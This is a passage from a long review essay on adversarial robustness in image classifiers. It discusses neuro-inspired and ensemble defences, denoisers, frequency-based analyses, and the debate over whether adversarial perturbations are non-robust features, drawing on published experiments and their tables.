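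They then built the VOneBlock, a front end with three stages. The first applies Gabor filters, small striped patterns that fade at the edges and respond to lines of a particular angle and width. They took the angles, widths and sizes from measurements of real neurons. The second stage imitates "simple" cells, which pass on only positive responses, and "complex" cells, which respond to a stripe wherever it falls within their small region. The third adds random noise whose variance equals the strength of the response, as in real neurons. An ordinary network, trained in the usual way, then processes the output.

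| ImageNet model | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 with VOneBlock | 71.7% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% |

The attacks went through the front end and averaged ten gradient samples at each step to reduce the effect of the noise. But their ℓ∞ budgets were only between 1/1020 and 1/255, and accuracy eventually fell to 0 at larger budgets.

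Most of the benefit depended on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, nearly back to the level of the ordinary network. When Dapello and colleagues trained with noise but switched it off for the attack, the network kept over half of its gain. This suggests that the noise not only confused the attacker but also led the later layers to learn more stable features. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), a follow-up, uses a VOneBlock without noise on small ImageNet pictures, so it omits the part that had contributed most against attacks.

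Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested the VOneBlock followed by a small network on CIFAR-10, at the standard budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 9.5 per cent, about the same as random guessing, compared with 31.5 per cent for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the VOneBlock scored slightly higher than adversarial training, at 27.6 per cent compared with 26.2 per cent. Taking the lower of each model's two scores, adversarial training leads by 26.2 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

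Su and Kempe did better by replacing the model of the cortex with a scattering transform, a fixed cascade of filters at several scales, followed by uniform random noise. The best version reached 24.8 per cent accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 46.1 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for adversarial training. Without noise, its accuracy under attack was almost zero. Closely imitating monkey neurons therefore seems unnecessary, but both front ends needed noise.

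### Several resolutions and a vote between layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) also takes ideas from biology, here the small, constant movements of the eye. Its classifier receives four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, shifts and changes of colour and contrast, so a perturbation has to work on all four.

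They added a second defence after training a small classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet-152. When they attacked the network's final output, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still predicted the right label, and only those on the last few predicted the wrong one. An attack on a middle layer fooled that layer's classifier but had little effect on those of the early and late layers. They therefore combined the classifiers' predictions by vote, hoping that no small perturbation could fool enough of them at once.

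A simple average would allow one badly fooled layer to decide the result. Their voting rule, CrossMax, first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of its scores. It then subtracts, for each class, the highest remaining score in any layer. Finally, it takes the median score for each class, or the third highest when the voters are layers of one network. In this invented example with three voters and the median, an attack has fooled only layer C:

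| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A, original scores | 5 | 2 |
| Layer B, original scores | 4 | 2 |
| Layer C, original scores | 0 | 20 |
| Average | 3 | 8 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

The average gives "car", but CrossMax gives "dog".

The best combination of three such models, without adversarial training, reached about 72 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The best earlier models reached 73.7 and 42.7 per cent. Attacks that started from a blank image also produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan took as a sign of real robustness.

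Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained single models with the published code, since the larger ones were not public. They then strengthened the attack in stages, always at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
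| PGD computed on a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| the same, averaging gradients over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| the same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a copy of the model without CrossMax and applying the result to the real model, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradients. Combining this attack with a second one lowered the final figures to 10.9 and 13.6 per cent. These figures are approximate because they come from only 100 test images per dataset, but the fall is far too large to be sampling error.

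The first version of this re-evaluation reported almost no robustness because of a programming error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the figures above include the correction. In a preliminary result, a stronger model that used all 54 layers kept over 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack, which stayed within the proper budget.

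Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the model, because they change what people see. At a lecture, the audience mostly gave the same labels as the model, calling an attacked image of a house a road and an attacked image of the sea a mountain. But this test used two images and a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also found interpretable changes in only some of their adversarial examples.

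Other researchers have continued to use the middle layers. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) proposes detecting adversarial examples first, then labelling them by an equal vote among the layers that had been most accurate on such examples. But when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked a layer directly, its accuracy fell to 0, so a layer that withstands attacks on the final output is not necessarily robust itself.

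### Denoisers in front of adversarially trained classifiers

It seems natural to combine a denoiser with adversarial training, so that the classifier can handle whatever the denoiser misses. Yet Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, found that a denoiser can make such a classifier much less robust. They put several denoisers in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and attacked the whole system on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

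| Denoiser | Clean images | PGD through the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| none | 82.4% | 43.3% |
| guided denoiser | 82.6% | 7.9% |
| APE-G | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% |
| joint adversarial training | 83.7% | 41.7% |

APE-G and NRP are two other learned denoisers. None of the denoisers noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images, so a test on those images would not have revealed the damage.

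Zhou and colleagues give two causes. The denoisers had been trained on attacks against the classifier alone, so they were not prepared for attacks that pass through the denoiser. A denoiser is also a neural network that an attacker can manipulate. Denoising increased the average difference between the attacked and clean images from 7.5 to 18.7. The classifier had learned to withstand changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and the denoiser turned a change within that limit into a much larger one. A Gaussian blur cannot do this, because it averages changes, and an average is never larger than the largest value in it.

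Retraining the denoisers on attacks against the whole system only partly solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues then developed the joint method in the last row, which also penalises the denoiser when an attack changes the classifier's features. A variant that updated the classifier's weights during the denoiser's training reached 43.9 per cent when they moved the denoiser to the same ResNet-18, only 0.6 points above the score without a denoiser. With two other adversarially trained classifiers, the variant scored slightly below the same classifiers without a denoiser. The method largely removed the harm that denoisers cause, but these results give little reason to add one.

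Standard tests can miss this weakness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) attached a denoiser to a fixed classifier and trained the denoiser adversarially for at most one pass, with very small adjustments. The combined model was fully differentiable, like the guided denoiser, but ordinary gradient attacks mostly failed against it. When the classifier had been adversarially trained at 2/255, the combined model was still 92.4 per cent accurate under AutoAttack's gradient attacks at 8/255.

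The denoiser had hardly changed the images, so Boytsov and colleagues computed adversarial examples for the classifier alone and ran them through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell to 15.2 per cent. This attack requires no knowledge of the denoiser, yet it was more effective than one that relied on the denoiser's gradients. When the system chose at random among three such models for each prediction, its accuracy was 90.8 per cent under AutoAttack with an added gradient-free attack, but 18.2 per cent when the attack ignored the denoisers.

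## The case that a filter treats the symptom and not the cause

Even a perfect filter would leave the classifier itself as vulnerable as before. Critics therefore object that filtering treats the symptom and not the cause.

### The argument

The objection has four steps:

1. A filter acts on the perturbation. It changes what reaches the classifier and leaves the classifier's weights as they were.
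2. The puzzle lies in the classifier: why does it react so strongly to a change that people do not notice?
3. A designer who sets out to remove the perturbation assumes that it is foreign matter and no part of what the picture really contains. Building the filter does not show that this is true.
4. So even a filter that stopped every attack would not explain adversarial examples.

Designers describe their work much as step 1 does. Liao and colleagues reasoned that because attackers add noise to an image, the natural response is to remove it, and they kept the classifier's weights fixed. They also criticised gradient-masking defences for not solving the model's vulnerability, but the same criticism applies equally to a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier.

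Step 3 is the least secure. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the patterns that only networks detect are real features of the world or artefacts, like lens flare in a photograph. If they are real, filtering them out discards information. A fall in accuracy on clean inputs would not show which they are, because artefacts can also help prediction.

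### The prediction about future attacks

Critics can add the stronger claim that attackers will find new perturbations as long as the cause remains. Salvatore and colleagues defend a version of this claim, arguing that no network can become robust while the images it confidently assigns to a class vary in far more dimensions than the images people would assign to that class.

The earlier two-pixel example shows that the explanatory claim can be true while the predictive one is false. With the threshold at 0.9, the blur stopped every attack within the budget without changing f, but it does not explain why f weights the two pixels as it does.

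For real classifiers, only experiments can test the prediction that attackers can get past a filter. Athalye and colleagues got past all five filters in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, which supports the prediction for those filters. The claim that filters do not explain adversarial examples would stand even if all five had withstood the attacks.

Adversarial examples may also have more than one cause. The researchers who proposed that they exploit non-robust features accept, in *Discussion and Author Responses*, that vulnerability can also arise from overfitting to a limited sample or from high dimensionality. A filter might then permanently block attacks that depend on one cause but not those that depend on the others.

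### What an explanation has to cover

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) found no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found none four years later. They list six facts that an explanation should cover:

- Adversarial examples exist for essentially all neural networks, whatever their architecture.
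- The perturbations usually look like noise.
- Adversarial examples transfer between networks that were trained independently.
- Adversarial training reduces the problem, but it needs a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy.
- Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, with more neurons that match concepts people recognise.
- A network can learn to classify clean images from adversarial images with wrong labels.

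Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, give CIFAR-10 figures for two of these facts. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 0.7 to 61.6 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent. For the last fact, they altered each training image with an attack aimed at a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image as that class. A new network trained only on these images classified 62.0 per cent of clean test images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

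In the experiment that produced the 62 per cent result, only the perturbations connected the images with their labels, yet the network still learned something true about clean pictures. This fits badly with the idea that perturbations are foreign noise, although they look like it. That idea also does not explain why the same perturbations should fool separately trained networks.

### Retraining and the boundary of the system

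One reply is that step 1 is often false, because many designers retrain the network on filtered images, which changes its weights. But the retrained network may be no less vulnerable.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, studied this in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the label, which is +1 or −1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The filter adds a random number with mean 1 and variance σ². For σ = 1 and a budget of 0.5, their formulas give these figures:

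| Stage | Correct before attack | Correct under attack | Share of initially correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| filter added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| retrained, with a majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the filter helps at first. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to suit the shifted inputs, which removes part of the gain. A majority vote over many random draws removes the rest. The filter never improves robust accuracy as it is usually measured, over all inputs.

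*Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022) reports a similar pattern in real networks. Fine-tuning an image network on pictures that had passed through up to six random transformations raised its accuracy on filtered images above 90 per cent, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. The paper explains that such training in effect teaches the model to ignore the filter.

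Retraining does not always end this way. The noisy front end used by Dapello and colleagues seems to have made the later layers themselves more robust, at least against very small perturbations, and in that case the objection fails at step 1.

Another reply is that whether the classifier is unchanged depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Xiao and Zheng (2019), in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*, train and run f(g(x)) as a single model. Their g attacks a separate, fixed network and adds the resulting perturbation to the image, changing each colour value by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. Because g is not designed to remove adversarial perturbations, their defence does not need the assumption in step 3 either.

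This reply is sound for security, since an owner needs the whole system to give right answers. But the question of why adversarial examples exist then applies to the whole system. Xiao and Zheng attribute its resistance partly to training on strong noise, but mainly to the difficulty of estimating gradients through g. They set out to make adversarial examples hard to find because eliminating them might be impossible, and this difficulty would explain why attackers fail but not why the examples exist.

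### Remedies with an unknown mechanism

Engineers and doctors often rely on remedies that they cannot explain. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, considers the claim that a treatment G causes recovery from a disease D, and leaves open whether an account of such claims should refer to mechanisms. If the account need not mention them, the claim is true as long as patients would recover if someone gave them G. By that standard, a defender can have good reason to install a filter even if it does not explain adversarial examples.

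The comparison with medicine is weaker when an attacker can study the filter and adapt to it. A trial helps predict how a drug will work in the next patient because no one is redesigning the disease to evade the drug. A defender who does not know why a filter works cannot tell which perturbations it will miss.

### The filter as an intervention

Researchers can also apply a filter and observe what changes, so filtering might provide evidence about the cause. On the interventionist account of causation, which Woodward helped develop, X causes Y, roughly, if changing X in the right way would change Y. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one, because air pressure drives both the reading and the storm.

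The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention I on X with respect to Y:

- I alone sets the value of X, overriding its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this rule if patients recover because of a placebo effect.
- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path through X.

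The effect of changing X from x′ to x is the difference in Y against a fixed background B:

Y(do x, B) − Y(do x′, B).

Removing the adversarial perturbation restores the right answer, so the perturbation is a cause of that particular error, and "symptom" is a loose word for it. But that doesn't explain why the classifier is so sensitive to such a small change. To find out, researchers have to change something in the classifier, such as its training data or how it represents features. An ordinary filter alters the input but leaves the classifier unchanged.

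Most filters are also imperfect interventions on X. A denoiser leaves part of the perturbation in place, which breaks the first condition. The guided denoiser seems to add changes of its own that favour the right label, which breaks the second. Tuning a filter on the same attacks used to test it breaks the third, and retraining the classifier breaks the fourth. Gradient masking can also make a filter look successful when it is not. A filter's success is therefore weak evidence about the cause until an experiment rules out these other explanations.

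A transformation can be informative with better controls. Crawford and colleagues made two sets of adversarial images, one by ordinary PGD and the other by a method that kept the images from fooling other copies of the network. They then applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used to train the network. The network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1 per cent of the ordinary adversarial images. It gave the attacker's label to only 3.9 per cent of the other set and returned 85.7 per cent of that set to their original labels.

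The same transformation had opposite effects on the two sets, which suggests at least two weaknesses, reliance on non-robust features and blind spots specific to one trained network. Crawford and colleagues think real examples lie on a spectrum between the two. By a separate measure, almost none of the successful PGD examples at 8/255 came from blind spots, so transformations of this kind would probably do little against them.

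Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to the test the puzzle requires because they changed the network. Superposition means that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap. They built a task in which they could recompute the correct label after any perturbation, and narrowed the middle layer to force features to overlap. When they made that layer as wide as the number of classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size they tried. To check whether the extra width itself was responsible, they kept the width fixed and added classes. Robust accuracy fell steadily.

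They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. No one has fully repeated the test in an ordinary image network. Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition there, so they could only test the reverse direction, and they found signs that adversarial training reduces superposition.

### Whether adversarial training has the same fault

Step 1 does not apply to adversarial training, which changes the classifier's weights. Gao and colleagues say that adversarial training provides "inherent robustness" and that random filters do not. But adversarial training also starts from perturbations, and its formula contains no theory of why they work, so its success does not explain adversarial examples either. It does produce a more robust classifier that researchers can compare with an ordinary one.

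Comparisons of ordinary and robust networks suggest that adversarial training reduces the cause of adversarial examples without removing it. Salvatore and colleagues found that, by one measure, the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. The figure was about 250 for the most robust networks and about 10 for natural images. Crawford and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that changes the features a network relies on. Adversarial training raised the average size of this perturbation from about 3/255 to 13/255, but the adversarially trained network was only 1.4 per cent accurate at 32/255.

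*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a clearer failure in a model that interprets infrared images. After the model was trained against one adversarial patch, that patch succeeded in 15.33 per cent of cases, but a patch recomputed for the retrained model succeeded in 78 per cent. The experimenters trained only a small set of added weights against that one patch, whereas standard adversarial training computes new attacks at every step. The result therefore mainly shows the weakness of training on fixed attacks.

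### Evidence that would count for each side

A single filter could refute the predictive claim if it kept robust accuracy high at the standard perturbation budget when placed in front of an unchanged, vulnerable classifier. The evidence would have to be either years of withstanding attacks designed with knowledge of the filter, or a proof that covers every perturbation within that budget. The claim would gain support if filters built on different principles kept failing, and if removing the proposed cause from a real network stopped attacks without any filter.

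Robust accuracy alone cannot show whether a filter treats the cause of adversarial examples or only a symptom. A filter's success would be evidence that it treats the cause only if the filter removed one specified pattern and nothing else, and a theory predicted in advance which attacks it would stop and on which networks. Critics who say filters treat only the symptom would have their best evidence if two ordinary image networks differed only in the proposed cause, and the same attacks, generated anew for each network with no filter, succeeded on one and failed on the other.

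## Whether the perturbation can be told apart from the picture

A filter receives only the sum x + δ of the picture and the perturbation. To be useful, it has to weaken δ and keep whatever in x indicates the right label, so δ and that part of x must differ in a way the filter can act on. The simplest case to check is a linear filter in front of a linear classifier.

### A linear filter and a linear score

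Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ and compares it with a threshold. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score. The largest possible shift is

ε · Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁.

A linear filter, such as a blur, multiplies the image by a matrix A. The defended score is

w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x.

The defended classifier is therefore another linear classifier, with weights Aᵀw, and the largest shift becomes ε‖Aᵀw‖₁.

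If four pixels have weights w = (3, −1, 1, 1), and a filter A replaces the first two pixels with their average and the last two with theirs, the new weights are Aᵀw = (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Perturbation | Filter | Shift in the score |
|---|---|---|
| ε(1, −1, 1, 1), the best attack on f | no | 6ε |
| the same perturbation | yes | 2ε |
| ε(1, 1, 1, 1), the best attack on f∘g | yes | 4ε |

In a test where the attacker doesn't know about the filter, the filter would appear to remove two thirds of the attack's effect, but it removes only one third. Such a test doesn't measure the difference between 2ε and 4ε, for the same reason as in the earlier two-pixel example.

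A smaller shift is still no guarantee of robustness, because the filter may also weaken the evidence for the label. Suppose that images of the two classes lie at +m·d and −m·d, where d is some pattern and m its strength, and that the threshold is zero. The attacker then needs a budget large enough to cancel the score:

| Pattern d | Score, no filter | Budget needed | Score, with filter | Budget needed |
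|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4m | 0.67m | 4m | m |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 6m | m | 2m | 0.5m |

In the first row, the classes differ in overall brightness, which the filter preserves, so the attacker needs a budget 50% larger than without the filter. In the second row, part of the evidence is the contrast between the first two pixels. The filter erases that contrast, so the attacker needs only half the original budget.

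A linear filter A cannot avoid this problem, because it transforms the perturbation δ in the same way as the picture x: A(x + δ) = Ax + Aδ. A median filter or a learned denoiser does not have to satisfy that equation, but it still has to rely on some property that distinguishes the perturbation from the picture.

### Whether perturbations are fine detail

To separate the perturbation from the picture, designers have most often relied on frequency. Any image can be broken down into a sum of wave patterns, and JPEG does this for each block. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, and high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that attackers mainly change the high frequencies, and argues that ordinary networks are fragile because they rely on those frequencies. If perturbations were generally concentrated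 there, a blur would remove most of the perturbation and leave the outlines by which people recognise objects.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the frequencies of PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10. Perturbations made against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, whereas natural images consist mostly of low ones. Those made against an adversarially trained network had much the same spectrum as natural images.

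They then added single waves to the images, without any attack, and the ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searched only the low frequencies would easily find errors, and that one should not expect JPEG to withstand worst-case perturbations. But their waves had an ℓ2 length of 4, eight times the usual budget, so the conclusion needed a test with real attacks.

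Some attacks of this kind already existed. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) reports that even random noise fools classifiers far more often when it contains only low frequencies. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested a gradient attack against the four best filters from the 2017 NIPS contest: the guided denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of shears, shifts, zooms and rotations, and a median filter. They put each filter in front of the same adversarially trained ImageNet network. At every step, the attack applied the discrete cosine transform to the perturbation, set all but the lowest frequencies to zero and transformed it back. In a typical run it kept about 18 per cent of the coefficients.

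Although the attacker knew the network but not the filters, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. They fooled the network as often with the guided denoiser as without it. Attacks restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies did worse, so the advantage of low frequencies did not come simply from searching a smaller space. The filters seem to have depended on perturbations being fine-grained.

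Sharma and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 for attacks that aimed at any wrong label, and they concede that people can see low-frequency changes of that size. The advantage of low-frequency perturbations disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images they consider too small to have a varied spectrum.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) attribute much of the disagreement to the choice of dataset. They measured which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. On CIFAR-10 these were mainly high, but on ImageNet and its smaller version TinyImageNet they were low to middle, even before adversarial training. They also found that people could not see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets at a budget of 4/255, so the visible changes in the earlier experiment may have come from its larger budget.

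They also trained networks on images from which they had randomly deleted frequencies. Deleting 90 per cent of the lowest quarter reduced accuracy by about 2 per cent on CIFAR-10, 10 per cent on TinyImageNet and 35 per cent on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter barely changed accuracy on the two larger datasets. On ImageNet, much of the attack's effect and much of the information that identifies the label lie in the same frequencies, so a blur strong enough to remove the perturbation would also damage the picture.

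Maiya and colleagues criticise the early experiments with blur and JPEG for testing only the high frequencies. Removing these stopped some attacks, so researchers inferred that the attacks were in the high frequencies. They could not test the low frequencies the same way, because removing those also removes the evidence for the label.

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on which frequencies the network relies on most, as well as on the dataset. If a network learns to use lower frequencies, an attacker can therefore shift the perturbation to lower frequencies too. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that training on blurred CIFAR-10 images gives robustness to high-frequency perturbations, but warns that this would be useless against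 perturbations spread over a wider range of frequencies.

High frequencies contain information that helps networks classify images. When Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs with only the highest frequencies left, accuracy exceeded 50 per cent, although people could see almost nothing in the images. Much of this information is also present in the low frequencies. When a filter removed high frequencies in both training and testing, clean accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 92.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2 to 70.8 per cent on ImageNet.

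### How much of the perturbation a filter has to remove

In *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020) used the exact perturbation to delete parts of it without changing the picture, which no real filter can do. Their ImageNet network labelled 79 per cent of clean images correctly and 11 per cent under FGSM at 8/255. Deleting a random half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and deleting 80 per cent raised it only to 17 per cent.

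The earlier formula for FGSM roughly predicts this result, which Niu and colleagues found surprising. A random fifth of the perturbation keeps about a fifth of the effect on the loss, about the same as a full attack at 1.6/255. On the same network, even a full FGSM attack at 1/255 reduced accuracy to 16.4 per cent.

They also split the perturbation into one coarse band and three bands of fine detail: horizontal, vertical and diagonal. Against PGD at 8/255, deleting any one band left accuracy at 2 per cent or below. Deleting the coarse, horizontal and vertical bands together restored it to 70 per cent. But a real filter would have to delete those bands from the picture too, leaving only diagonal fine detail.

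### Perturbations that teach a network to classify

Frequency describes the form of a perturbation but not what it means to a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that perturbations often consist of patterns that really do help to predict the label. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

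E[ y · φ(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[ min over δ of y · φ(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. If the average agreement is 0.5 and an attacker can always lower it by 0.8, it falls to −0.3, and the feature then points to the wrong class on average. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

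To test whether perturbations contain such features, they devised a relabelling experiment. They perturbed each training image towards a target class, labelled it as that class, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. In one version they chose each target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule that moved every class to another, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". Crawford and colleagues later repeated the experiment with random targets.

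| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The last row is the strongest evidence, because in that training set the visible shape of a dog always goes with the label "frog". A network that relied on shapes would therefore call clean dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network must have learned from the perturbations what real frogs have in common. Crawford and colleagues also repeated the fixed-target version and obtained 33.4 per cent.

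The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks that train on similar data should learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features in one network should fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

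### What real evidence in the perturbation means for a filter

If a perturbation towards "frog" contains patterns that help to identify real frogs, a filter that removes those patterns from an attacked image of a dog will also remove them from a clean image of a frog. This discards useful evidence, but the filter may still be worth using. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a model in which the inputs of two classes follow normal distributions around +μ and −μ, with covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier is linear and has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it gives great weight to a small difference between the classes if that difference is consistent.

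Take two independent measurements. The first averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative, but the best classifier weights the second ten times as heavily. At a budget of 0.2, an attacker can reverse the second measurement and barely affect the first. Suppose a filter deletes the second:

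| Classifier | Correct before attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| uses both measurements | 92.1% | 44.4% |
| filter deletes the second | 84.1% | 78.8% |

The filter lowers clean accuracy by 8 points and raises robust accuracy by 34 points, even against an attacker who knows about it. Filtering can therefore still be useful when the perturbation contains real evidence, although removing that evidence reduces clean accuracy. The filter works well here because the fragile evidence is in a separate measurement.

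In photographs nobody can pick out the fragile evidence so neatly. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove it from the training data with the help of an adversarially trained network. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as x in the network's last hidden layer. The new image kept the features that the robust network used, and its other features had no connection with the label. They then trained an ordinary network on the new images. Crawford and colleagues repeated this on CIFAR-10, with a control that used an ordinary network to build the images:

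| Training | Clean | At 3/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| ordinary, images built with the robust network | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Removing non-robust features from the training data gave substantial robustness to small perturbations, but almost none to perturbations of the standard size. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, most successful attacks at that size still used non-robust features. They suggest that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so a network can learn non-robust features even from images meant to contain only robust ones.

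*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of non-robust features. Some are artefacts of a dataset and have no connection with robust features, so a filter could in principle remove them without harming the evidence that people use. Others look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with patterns that belong to robust features, which would make them much harder to filter out separately.

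### Objections to the experiment

Several researchers published comments on the relabelling experiment in August 2019. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. With random targets it reached 23.5 per cent on clean CIFAR-10 images, so such traces explain part of the original result. The original total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3 per cent, which makes their share larger than in Goh's comparison with 88 per cent, a figure that appears to come from Restricted ImageNet. With fixed targets the linear classifier scored 6.8 per cent, which is below chance. Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had included the fixed-target version to deal with this problem, and Goh agrees that it provides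 stronger evidence.

The definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism. Goh pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) that adding a useless, fragile pattern to a robust feature produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust under the definition. According to the reply, the definition does allow this, but the experiment rules it out, because an attack on such a feature would reverse only its useless part, and a network trained on the fixed-target images would then fail on clean ones.

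*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent accuracy, and used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images. A new network trained only on the 18,768 images the first had mislabelled reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the test set. On this view, the relabelling experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, including its errors.

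Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network can pass on useful features in this way only if it has them, which is what they had claimed. They also pointed to another comment, Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, as evidence that distillation is not the whole story. Nakkiran built perturbations that fooled one network but left ten others, trained separately, giving the right answer. These also matched the first network's outputs, so distillation alone would predict that a new network could learn from them. It could not:

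| Perturbation at 8/255 | Also fools a new network | Clean accuracy after training on it, fixed targets |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's method | 0.8% | 2.5% |

This answers Wallace well, but it also proves that some adversarial examples contain no useful evidence. Nakkiran also gives an artificial case, in which the task is to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones and one label in ten is wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1, yet a ResNet-18 that had memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every image after a change of 0.01. Overall brightness decides the class, so a perturbation that small carries practically no evidence.

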